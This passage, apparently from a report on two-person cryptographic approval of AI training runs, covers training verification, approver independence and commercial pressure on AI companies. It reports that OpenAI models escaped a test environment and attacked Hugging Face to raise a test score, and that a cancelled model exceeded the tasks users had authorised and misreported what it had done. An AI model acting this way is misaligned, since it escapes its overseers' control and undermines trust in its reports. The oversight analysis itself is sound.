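| Model locking | One to five years of development | The outside key holders, or an owner who breaks into the chips | A model in use that nobody released |
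| Expiring licence | Perhaps a year in firmware, longer in hardware | The licence issuer, or an owner who alters the meter or throttle | A data centre using more power than its licensed work would need |
| Flexible guarantees | Several years of development | Whoever can sign new rules, or an owner who defeats the enclosure | A signed rule change, or a chip that can no longer sign |

### Why Ansari calls joint control speculative

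Ansari rates joint cryptographic control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four readiness ratings, used for concepts with no clear route to a working system. It is the only one of the survey's 20 mechanisms with that rating alone.

The rating suits chips that several governments must unlock together. It seems too harsh for a company's own two-person rule, because a scheduler that counts signatures is far simpler than a new kind of chip. The company would still have to solve the problems Ansari lists. An issuing ceremony covers much of the key management. Deputies and deadlines help when a signatory doesn't respond, but a person has to authorise the deputy, because a chip can't detect whether the signatory is ill or refusing. Nearly all the delay comes from waiting for people, since the cryptography adds well under a second. People also have to decide who the signatories should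 be, because no protocol can settle that.

### When the run differs from the approved one

An enforcement point that checks only the start of a run can't detect what happens afterwards. Engineers might change settings, divide the work into smaller jobs, or train the finished model further.

Changed settings are the easiest to catch, because the scheduler can recheck the hashes whenever the run restarts. An auditor who arrives later needs a record of what the cluster did. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements about the data, code, settings, hardware and running times, tied to the hash of the model that the company deploys. A signed statement can still be false, so the auditor also has to know who observed the run.

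The platform in *AIBoMGen* (2026) runs the job itself and signs the record, but its prototype handles only tasks on tables and images. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) used security chips found in most servers to tie a model to its code and training data. Its prototype covered only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and no outsider had audited it.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most practical check on a whole training run. After each update to the weights, the system adds a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data to a signed chain. It then replays a random sample of the updates to see whether they give the recorded results. The fingerprint is designed so that a secret edit to the weights must either change the fingerprint or alter many weights at once, and a replay can more easily catch an edit that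 alters many weights.

Random replay is good at catching repeated cheating. Suppose the system replays 1% of updates and a replay always exposes a false one. A single false update has a 1% chance of being caught, but the chance of catching at least one of 300 false updates is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On a 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They haven't shown that these figures hold for frontier models. The fast version runs a disguised program on the trainer's computers and assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify it, which is a big assumption if the approvers distrust the trainer.

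Replays don't always match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. *OVIG* (2026) measures how much honest runs of the same training differ, then looks for larger deviations. It is meant for companies that pay someone else to adapt their models. *PoTS* (2025) describes an auditor who checks individual steps during training to catch hidden backdoors early. This shortcut relies on the last layers of a language model being sensitive to such attacks, so it provides weaker evidence than a full replay.

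Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal less to the auditor, but Liu and Sharma consider them too slow for whole training runs. The fastest one they cite takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. Proofs of narrower claims look more promising. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has the developer commit to a version of the model before the auditor chooses a test, then prove the result for that version. This would have prevented the invented audit from testing an earlier model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly ties fine-tuning to declared data and rules.

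| Term of the approval package | What current methods can confirm | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | The hashes match at each restart, and sampled updates follow the declared method | Updates that nobody replayed |
| Training data | The recorded data went into this model | Whether the data was suitable |
| Test results | The result belongs to one exact version of the model | Whether the test measures the danger |
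| Compute limit | The declared jobs stayed within it | Jobs that nobody declared |
| One run only | The scheduler accepted the package once | Runs on other computers |

### Undeclared runs, later training and copied weights

The last two rows of the table are hard to check because even a perfect record of one run doesn't rule out that another took place. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, could in theory have appeared as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. A scheduler should therefore check the combined size of jobs that share code, data or weights, as well as the size of each job.

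The computers used for training needn't be in one building either. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training. *Agora* (2026) lets any computer with its software request to join a training run over the internet. Each computer must still identify itself before joining, but whoever organises the run controls that check.

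An inspector can look for hidden runs by accounting for all of a company's computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests giving each job a certificate that states how many chip-hours the job used. If the chip-hours on the certificates don't add up to the total capacity of the chips, the company has left something out. The check fails if the company has chips that the inspector doesn't know about.

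Accounting of this kind can miss fine-tuning jobs. As a rough example, suppose a company has 100,000 H100 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. They would need about 58 days for the run of 2 × 10^26 operations in the sample approval package, so the company could hardly hide a second run of that size. But if the records leave 5% of a month's chip-hours unexplained, that is enough for about 5 × 10^24 operations. Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the original training, which here means less than 2 × 10^24 operations, so the company could fit two such jobs into the unexplained hours.

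Fine-tuning is easier to control through the weights than through the amount of compute used. If the weights are encrypted, the approvers can require a new package for any job that needs to load them, including jobs that use too little compute to reach any threshold.

None of these methods can recover weights that someone has already copied in unencrypted form. Replacing the approvers' shares or letting a licence expire doesn't affect the copy, which will run on any suitable computer that doesn't check for approval. Approvers who unlock weights for a test should therefore treat every machine that receives the weights as part of the release.

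### What a day of waiting costs

If 100,000 chips sit idle for a day at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the cost is 100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million. That price is now too low. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives these prices for 28 November:

| Nvidia chip | Price per chip-hour | One idle day for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $7.1 million |
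| H200 | $6.88 | $16.5 million |
| B200 | $9.52 | $22.8 million |
| B300 | $10.85 | $26.0 million |

A company needs fewer of the newer chips for the same run, so the rows don't compare equal amounts of work. The prices are also estimates implied by market data. For the H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price at $3.53 an hour in October. At the transaction and advertised prices, an idle day would cost $6.6 million and $8.5 million respectively. The B200 is harder to price. In September, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported $6.75 an hour from a trading platform, which would make an idle day cost $16.2 million.

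The real cost of an approval could be much lower than these figures, because the chips can do other work while the approvers read, or higher, because the figures leave out any sales lost by releasing a model late. A company that submits its package two weeks before the chips become free pays nothing for a two-week review. The expensive delays come from late requests and from reviews in the middle of a run, and these delays may also affect the approvers' judgement.

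### One approval or several

At $2.95 per chip-hour, the 58-day run would cost about $411 million. The company could ask for one approval at the start or a new one before each quarter of the run. The comparison below assumes that every review takes one day and the chips are idle during it.

| | One approval at the start | Approval for each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of idle chips | $7 million | $28 million |
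| Most the company can spend before the next review | $411 million | $103 million |
| Evidence for the approvers | The plan and tests of earlier models | The same, plus tests of the unfinished model after each quarter |

The three extra reviews add about 5% to the cost of the run. If the model shows a dangerous ability on day 17, the approvers can refuse to continue at the halfway review on day 29. With a single approval, the run continues to day 58 unless someone inside the company stops it.

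The company can avoid most of the idle time by sending the approvers a saved version of the model five days before each limit and training up to the limit while they test it. The approvers would then judge a version that lacks up to five days of training, or about 9% of the run. If the model is improving quickly, the company may prefer to pay for the idle chips.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents already in use. People affected by an agent periodically decide whether it may continue, and their decision becomes a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. If they don't renew the licence, the agent stops. The design is theoretical. It requires more support to start an agent than to keep one running, which would be a poor rule for training because a later stage can be more dangerous than the first. The scheme also excludes catastrophic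 and irreversible harm, so it doesn't cover the decisions that matter most here.

Approval in stages also lets the approvers use encryption to control training. They can't use it to stop a run from starting, but at the end of each quarter the cluster can encrypt the unfinished model with their joint public key and erase the unencrypted copy. The company then needs the approvers' key shares to continue, just as it does to release a model. Without them, it would have to start training again, unless someone had kept an unencrypted copy.

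## How often a second approver stops a bad decision

Requiring two people to approve a training run is worthwhile only if one approver sometimes stops a run that the other would have allowed. The earlier estimate that a bad run passes a 2-of-2 rule 1% of the time assumed that the approvers judge independently. Nobody has tested that assumption on AI approvals, but economists and psychologists have tested pairs in games about bribery and lying, and hospital researchers have counted the medication errors that a second nurse catches. Pairs often did worse than independent judgement would predict, and in some experiments they did worse than one person alone.

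### Bribery and lying in pairs

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the two-person rule under the name "four-eyes principle". *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich. One player acted as a firm and could send a bribe to an official. An official who kept the bribe then chose whether to return the favour. Returning it gave the firm 16 points but took 4 from the official and 24 from the public. The public's losses fell on other participants or reduced a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

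In some groups, one official decided alone. In others, two officials decided together, and the honest option won unless both chose corruption. They first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's vote and voted again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages before a final vote.

A single official completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. If two officials with the same tendency judged independently, they would complete about 6% (0.25 × 0.25). Schickora's pairs completed 47%, or 42% when they had to share the bribe.

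About half of the 47% of deals that ended in corruption began with a disagreement. The officials' first votes differed in 32% of deals, and 73% of those still ended in corruption, although the objector could have stopped them by refusing to change her mind. Both officials favoured corruption from the start in only 24% of deals. So if the first votes had been final, the pairs would have been about as corrupt as a single official, despite the extra veto.

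The chat messages help explain why objectors gave in. Only 12% of the 132 statements mentioned harm to others. When someone did raise it, an argument for continuing the profitable exchange followed in the same conversation more than three-quarters of the time.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied lying instead of bribery. Player A rolled a die in private and reported a number. Player B saw the report, then also rolled in private and reported a number. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number of euros. Otherwise, they earned nothing. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time. In the main version, 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5% of their rounds, while 36 people who made both rolls alone reported matches in 55% of theirs.

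Player B is much like an approver who countersigns, because he sees player A's report before making his own. In five of the 20 pairs, player A reported a six every time. All five of their partners reported a match every time, compared with only five of the other 15 partners. The pairs' shared interest also mattered, since matches fell to about 42% when player B earned a fixed amount whatever he reported. The paired versions of the experiment involved 280 people in total, and a British follow-up with another 236 had similar results.

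Experimental evidence on the four-eyes principle is mixed. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) applied it to the people paying the bribe. Requiring two people to agree had no effect in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

The difference may arise because Schickora's pairs could talk and Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's couldn't, a contrast Horten (2018) points out in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*. Horten tested this with 177 people at the University of Passau, in an experiment where two officials both had to accept a bribe for it to succeed.

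| | No communication | 30-second chat before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| An individual official accepts | 50% | 52% |
| Both officials accept | 25% | 41% |
| Both officials refuse | 25% | 38% |

The chat hardly changed how willing each official was to accept a bribe, but it made the two much more likely to decide the same way. This result comes from a student seminar paper and is weak evidence on its own, because participants received snacks instead of money and a torn sheet of blank paper represented the harm to society. But it fits what happened in Schickora's chats.

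### Double-checking medicines

Bribery games test how people respond to temptation, but many bad approvals would be honest mistakes, more like medication errors. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent check, each nurse works through the details without knowing the other's answer, while in a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by reading out the dose.

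Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant difference, and one measured only how often nurses double-checked when required. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

One of the good studies was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Double checks caught a wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for single checks. For a wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%. The comparison is uncertain because the sample was small and the two groups handled different drugs. Independent checks caught more errors than primed ones, and some junior nurses didn't correct a senior colleague's mistake.

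Real wards seldom have independent checks. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses made an independent check for 36 (1%) and a primed check for 92.5%. The primed checks made no measurable difference to errors. Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine* gives error rates of 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without, although most errors were minor.

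When double-checking was optional, nurses chose it for 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Independence probably doesn't explain the difference, because Patient Safety Solutions reports that only 1.7% of these optional cases involved an independent check. Nurses may pay more attention to checks they choose to make, or careful nurses may choose to make more checks.

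*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, March 2026) reports a randomised trial of checks that really were independent. The researchers planted errors in simulated drug rounds for 82 nurses.

| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by an independent pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
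| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The fall in the last row could be due to chance, but less experienced nurses clearly didn't get the expected benefit from working in pairs. The researchers found signs of social loafing, which means making less effort when someone else shares the task. These nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

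Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Konwinski, Steenland and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks*, found no difference in errors or harm after a children's intensive care unit did this for most drugs. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year British programme that will trial a safe single check. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices instead defends the judicious use of independent checks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. That position seems better suited to AI approvals, which are few and important enough to justify the time an independent check takes.

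### Calculating the effect of shared mistakes

Suppose each of two approvers would wrongly approve a bad run with probability p. The correlation, r, measures how much their mistakes coincide. It is 0 if one approver's mistake makes the other's no more likely, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. The chance that both approve the bad run is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The formula is equivalent to assuming that one approver copies the other in a fraction r of cases and judges independently in the rest. A bad run gets through with probability p when the approver copies and p² when the approver judges independently. The average over all cases is r × p + (1 − r) × p², which is the formula rearranged.

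With p = 10% and r = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. The last column below assumes that each approver also wrongly refuses a good run 10% of the time, with the same correlation.

| Correlation | If one approver errs, chance that the other does too | Bad run passes | Good run blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
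| One approver only | – | 10% | 10% |

When the two approvers' judgments have a correlation of 0.9, the second review adds little to the first. Approvers who judge independently add more protection, but between them they will also block more good runs.

The experiments give a rough idea of how correlated two approvers' decisions are in practice. In Horten's game, the correlation between the officials' decisions was 0 without communication and about 0.58 with the chat. In the 2026 nursing trial, one nurse missed 33.7% of errors and a pair missed 22.3%. If the two nurses had judged independently, a pair would have missed only 11.4%, so the implied correlation is about 0.49. For the experienced nurses, the implied correlation is about 0.17.

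For the less experienced nurses, the formula gives 1.3, which is impossible because correlation alone can't make a pair worse than one person. Either the result was partly chance, or each nurse made more mistakes when working in a pair, as social loafing would predict. So a company that adds a second approver can't assume that the first will stay as careful.

Approvers who all rely on the same evidence can all be misled by it, however many there are. Suppose a misleading test report fools everyone who reads it in 5% of bad runs. In the other 95%, each approver independently makes a mistake about 5.3% of the time, so each one's total error rate is about 10%. Two approvers then let 5.3% of bad runs through, and three let 5.0% through. Adding more readers of the same report can't bring the figure below 5%, but one approver who commissions a different test might.

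### Making reviews more independent

Two approvers are likely to make the same mistakes if they read the same summary, answer to the same manager or discuss the package before forming a view. An approver who has seen a colleague's signature is also more likely to repeat that colleague's mistakes, especially if the colleague is more senior. Koyama and colleagues suggest that checks may never be fully independent, because a checker who knows whose work she is checking will be influenced by that person's reputation.

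The most useful remedy is probably to give the approvers different evidence. One could examine the company's test results while the other commissions a separate test or inspects the model's raw answers. Each should also write down an estimate of the model's abilities before reading the company's conclusion, as a nurse making an independent check works out the dose before seeing a colleague's answer. Choosing approvers who report to different people or work for different organisations removes another shared influence.

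The approvers can also keep their votes secret from each other at first. In the earlier example of an audit, one officer approved a release two minutes after the other and gave identical reasons. The log would have shown him his colleague's vote. Commitments can prevent this in three steps:

1. Each approver hashes her name, the package's hash, her vote, her reasons and a long random string, and posts only the resulting hash to the log.
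2. Once all the hashes are in, the approvers reveal what they committed to.
3. Those who voted yes then release their values for the package's key.

Including the name stops an approver from copying a colleague's hash and later revealing the same vote as his own. Step 3 has to come last because releasing a key value early would reveal a yes vote. The approvers could still compare views in conversation, so the company also needs a rule against that.

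Banning all discussion between approvers would go too far. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* describes a randomised trial in which emergency doctors regularly checked each other's decisions. The checks significantly reduced adverse events, mainly by reducing near misses. Unlike Schickora's officials, who could both profit from a wrong decision, the doctors presumably both wanted to get it right.

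A company can't always know which of these situations its approvers are in. One compromise is to let them talk after they have revealed their votes. An approver could then change a yes to a no freely, but would need new evidence and a new package to change a no to a yes. This would delay some good runs, but it would keep objectors from giving in the way Schickora's did.

A company could try to measure the correlation between its approvers' errors by giving them old packages with planted flaws, much as the researchers planted errors for the nurses. It would need many packages, because chance could easily hide the correlation in a small test. With 40 flawed packages and approvers who each miss 10% of them, the expected number missed by both is about 0.4 if their errors are independent and 2.2 if the correlation is 0.5. Even a test that small would show whether anyone was approving packages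 without reading them.

### Too many approvals

Repetition seems to make checks superficial. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations and interviews in children's hospital units, describes a rule requiring two nurses to sign for each medicine. The nurses complied using primed checks that the researchers considered "performative at best". The nurses were short of staff and time, and some saw no point in checking a familiar drug again. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right today".

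*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found similar obstacles, including interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the risk was low. It recommends reserving mandatory checks for riskier situations. This research explains why people skip or rush checks, but it doesn't show how quickly missed errors increase with the number of checks.

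By contrast, *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units where a second nurse checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that checked every drug. The estimate is very imprecise, with a range of about 2 to 19, and units that look harder for errors may report more of them. Units with no second check didn't differ significantly from those that checked every drug, so it's hard to attribute the extra errors to too little checking.

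An AI company should have far fewer approvals than a hospital. Westbrook mentions a children's hospital that gives more than 3,000 doses a day, while the AI company in the earlier example had forty decisions a year. Volume would become a problem mainly if the company applied the two-person rule to every restart and minor change of settings. The approvers would then see mostly harmless requests and might give the important one the same quick look.

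### From small stakes to large ones

The exact percentages from these experiments don't apply to AI training runs. Schickora's participants earned about €14 on average. Weisel and Shalvi found that doubling the payments didn't change how often pairs lied, but the increase was only a few pounds, and people may behave differently when hundreds of millions of dollars depend on their decision.

In some ways, approving a training run should be easier than checking a drug, because the approvers have days instead of minutes and can ask for more tests. But experts can disagree about whether a model's risks are acceptable, while a dose is either right or wrong. Bad packages may also be rare. The nurses in the 2026 trial had 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses, so they had good reason to stay alert. An approver who has seen only sound packages for three years may expect the next one to be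 sound too. Koyama and colleagues note that the value of double checks against rare but catastrophic errors, which matter most here, remains untested.

The general pattern is more likely to carry over. People who share information, incentives or a conversation tend to make the same mistakes, and those influences are still present in a large training run. Until a company has evidence about its own approvers, a correlation of about 0.5 is a more sensible planning assumption than 0.

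It is also unclear whether approvers behave better when the record names them, because none of these experiments compared named decisions with anonymous ones. The nurses in the hospital units signed for each medicine, but many of their checks were still superficial. Inspecting how people carry out the check may work better. Zhao and colleagues report that audits using barcode scans improved compliance with double-checking, though the evidence was limited and people can comply without checking independently.

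Naming approvers could even discourage them from objecting. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in which participants could exaggerate their results for money and a leader chose whether to check. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. An approver who keeps questioning her colleagues' packages may therefore lose some of their trust, even if she is doing her job well. The company could reduce this risk by showing colleagues only the result of a vote and letting the auditor see who refused. With just two approvers, though, each can still work out how the other voted.

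## Approvers under commercial pressure

An approver who keeps questioning packages risks losing her colleagues' goodwill, and her pay, her job and the company's finances may also depend on the run going ahead. No cryptographic check can detect these pressures, because a valid share proves only that someone used her key. She would release the same value, with an equally valid proof, if her manager had ordered her to sign despite her doubts, if she hadn't opened the package, or if somebody had removed the worst test result before sending it to her.

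Checkable approvals can even help whoever is pressuring the approver. In an electronic election, voters who can prove how they voted can sell their votes, and an employer can punish them for voting the wrong way. To prevent this, *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) proposes a system that lets a voter make a fake credential and give it to the person threatening her. The system appears to accept votes cast with the fake credential but doesn't count them. An approver can't protect herself with a fake share, because a share is useful only if others can check it, and anyone pressuring her can check it too.

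### How pressure reaches an approver

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports from a securities filing that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can hardly meet them without much higher sales, which probably depend on new models, although they don't oblige it to release any particular model. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors' money "bets on speed" and keeps AI companies from slowing down.

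Approvers may also own shares in the company. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were at $98.85 on the morning of 30 November. At that price, an officer with 10,000 shares would lose nearly $100,000 if her refusal to approve a major release lowered the share price by 10%.

| Route | How it works | Trace in the approval record |
|---|---|---|
| Equity and pay | Her shares or bonus lose value if she refuses. | None, unless the record lists her financial interests |
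| Launch date | The company announces the date before the review ends. | Very little time between the test results and the approval |
| Rivals | Colleagues argue that a competitor will release a similar model anyway. | The argument appears in her reasons, if she is candid |
| Spending commitments | The company is already paying for the chips, so every day of review looks like waste. | Approvals that always arrive just before the chips become free |
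| Replacement | The company moves a reluctant approver and appoints a more willing one. | A change to the list of authorised keys around the time of a refusal |
| Narrowed question | The company asks whether the filters work, not whether it should release the model. | A package that covers less than earlier ones did |
| Weakened criteria | The company lowers the standard until the same results pass. | A new version of the policy shortly before the approval |

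The last three routes leave the clearest traces because each changes a document. A trace is only a reason to investigate, since an approver may have asked to change jobs. Companies also sometimes announce a weaker standard. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any such change publicly.

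Commercial pressure most increases the chance that a bad run is approved when the company can replace approvers who refuse. In the earlier example, each approver approved a bad run 10% of the time, so two independent approvers let 1% through. Suppose the company can replace each approver up to four times. The chance that at least one of the five people in a given position approves is then 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%, and the chance of getting both approvals is about 17%. The enforcement point would accept them because two authorised people signed.

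The argument about rivals is the hardest for a conscientious approver to dismiss, because refusing may give the lead to a less careful company. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a game in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both held back. An approver may also hear this argument whenever her company is in a hurry, whether or not it is true.

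### The joint safety board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft once had something close to a two-company approval rule. Microsoft said in a 2023 description of its safety practices that the companies had set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Models that crossed agreed capability thresholds needed a review before their first release, and the board had reviewed several, including GPT-4.

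But Microsoft had reportedly tested GPT-4 on users before that review. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation published on 7 April 2026, which drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to that account, Microsoft tested the model in India in 2022 through its Bing search engine, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* had already described signs of such a test, including evidence of serious problems. In June 2024, Microsoft denied to the New York Times that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that it had tried an early version on a small scale before the board's review, and said that the board had approved the tests later.

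The test came up again in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI over its shift from nonprofit to profit-making. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports the testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee. She said the model posed no great risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents and follow its safety processes reliably. Under cross-examination, she accepted that building highly capable AI would probably be very expensive.

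*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says that in the winter of 2022 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India. Futurism reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board.

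Toner made a broader complaint on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman had withheld information from the directors for years and that they learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's removal and return, replied that an outside review had found that the old board didn't remove Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

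Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI argued Musk's lawsuit was mainly meant to undermine a competitor. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The trial was about OpenAI's structure and purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of the safety board is right.

Cryptography would have helped with some of this. A director who hears that the board approved three additions could ask for three sets of signatures, and Murati could have asked for a signed waiver. If the enforcement point had accepted only signed approvals and waivers, nobody could have released the model by making a claim about what the lawyers had said. In India, the outcome would have depended on where the weights were. Microsoft needed a working copy to build its search product, and once it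 had an unencrypted one, OpenAI could no longer stop a test by withholding a share.

### Reviews that run out of time

Signatures are much less useful when approvers sign after a hurried review. OpenAI employees told the Washington Post in 2024 that the company had rushed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week that spring, and had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

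An OpenAI representative gave a different account in the same report, which the Sun Journal republished. He said the team had the full support of top executives. It had rehearsed the tests for weeks and scheduled evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The company's leaders had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, they would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This fallback was sensible because an approver will find it much easier to refuse a model if the company can launch an approved alternative on schedule.

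In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers now had days for work that had once taken months. A person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper also reported that testers often worked on earlier versions of a model than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that the earlier versions were essentially identical to the released ones.

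A shorter review isn't always worse, since automated tests can repeat in an afternoon what took people weeks. But these tests mostly check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the slow discoveries in GPT-4 suggest that open-ended exploration takes time. An approval record can show that a review lasted six days, but not what the testers would have found if they had continued for sixty.

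In the most serious case, in 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security followed. Business Standard's version of the article includes no response from OpenAI.

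Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Better monitoring could have shortened the incident, though it might not have prevented it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

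Neither employee had the power to stop the tests. If one of them had held a necessary share, the executives would have had to persuade her, replace her or wait. But this would have been true only if the approval package covered the tests, and many companies would probably treat internal testing as too routine to need approval.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing two figures for each model: how long the company took to build it, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review that the team had defined in advance. They don't claim that any particular ratio between the two is safe. The figures would show whether review is falling behind development, and whether the company is starting a new model before dealing with the problems in the last one.

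### When companies have stopped

Commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a company from pausing training or cancelling a release. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its own training (Axios, July 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests. The confirmation came a day before the company's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't reliably stay within the tasks users had authorised or tell them accurately what it had done (Kapoor, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns*, 2026).

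The cancellation is good evidence that a company can give up a scheduled launch, but weaker evidence that the same people would have refused in the spring, before an attack drew the world's attention to OpenAI's testing. By September, another incident would probably have harmed the company more than a missed launch.

Anthropic says no safety or security incident prompted its delay in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says the purpose was to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months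 apart.

At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, six weeks of revenue comes to almost $8 billion. The delay costs much less than that, because the company can keep selling its existing models and loses only some of the extra sales the next one would bring. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh, although other factors may have contributed.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might simply have finished a round of training and needed the chips for other work. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement. A signed refusal to approve a dated package, along with records of what the chips were used for instead, would be much better evidence.

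Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough. He thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) models a separate measure from the same essay, in which a company waits before using each new model for its own research. In this model, a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The effect is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The waits also add up because they apply to every new model, while the training delay happens once.

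A single delay can still be useful. Six weeks may be long enough to secure a set of weights against theft, which was one of Anthropic's stated reasons for wanting the time. An approver who refuses a run can reasonably hope to get its problems fixed, but she can't expect to slow the industry.

Companies have a reason to publicise the stops that reflect well on them, and they publish no list of the runs that went ahead over somebody's objection. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the record more mixed. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances.

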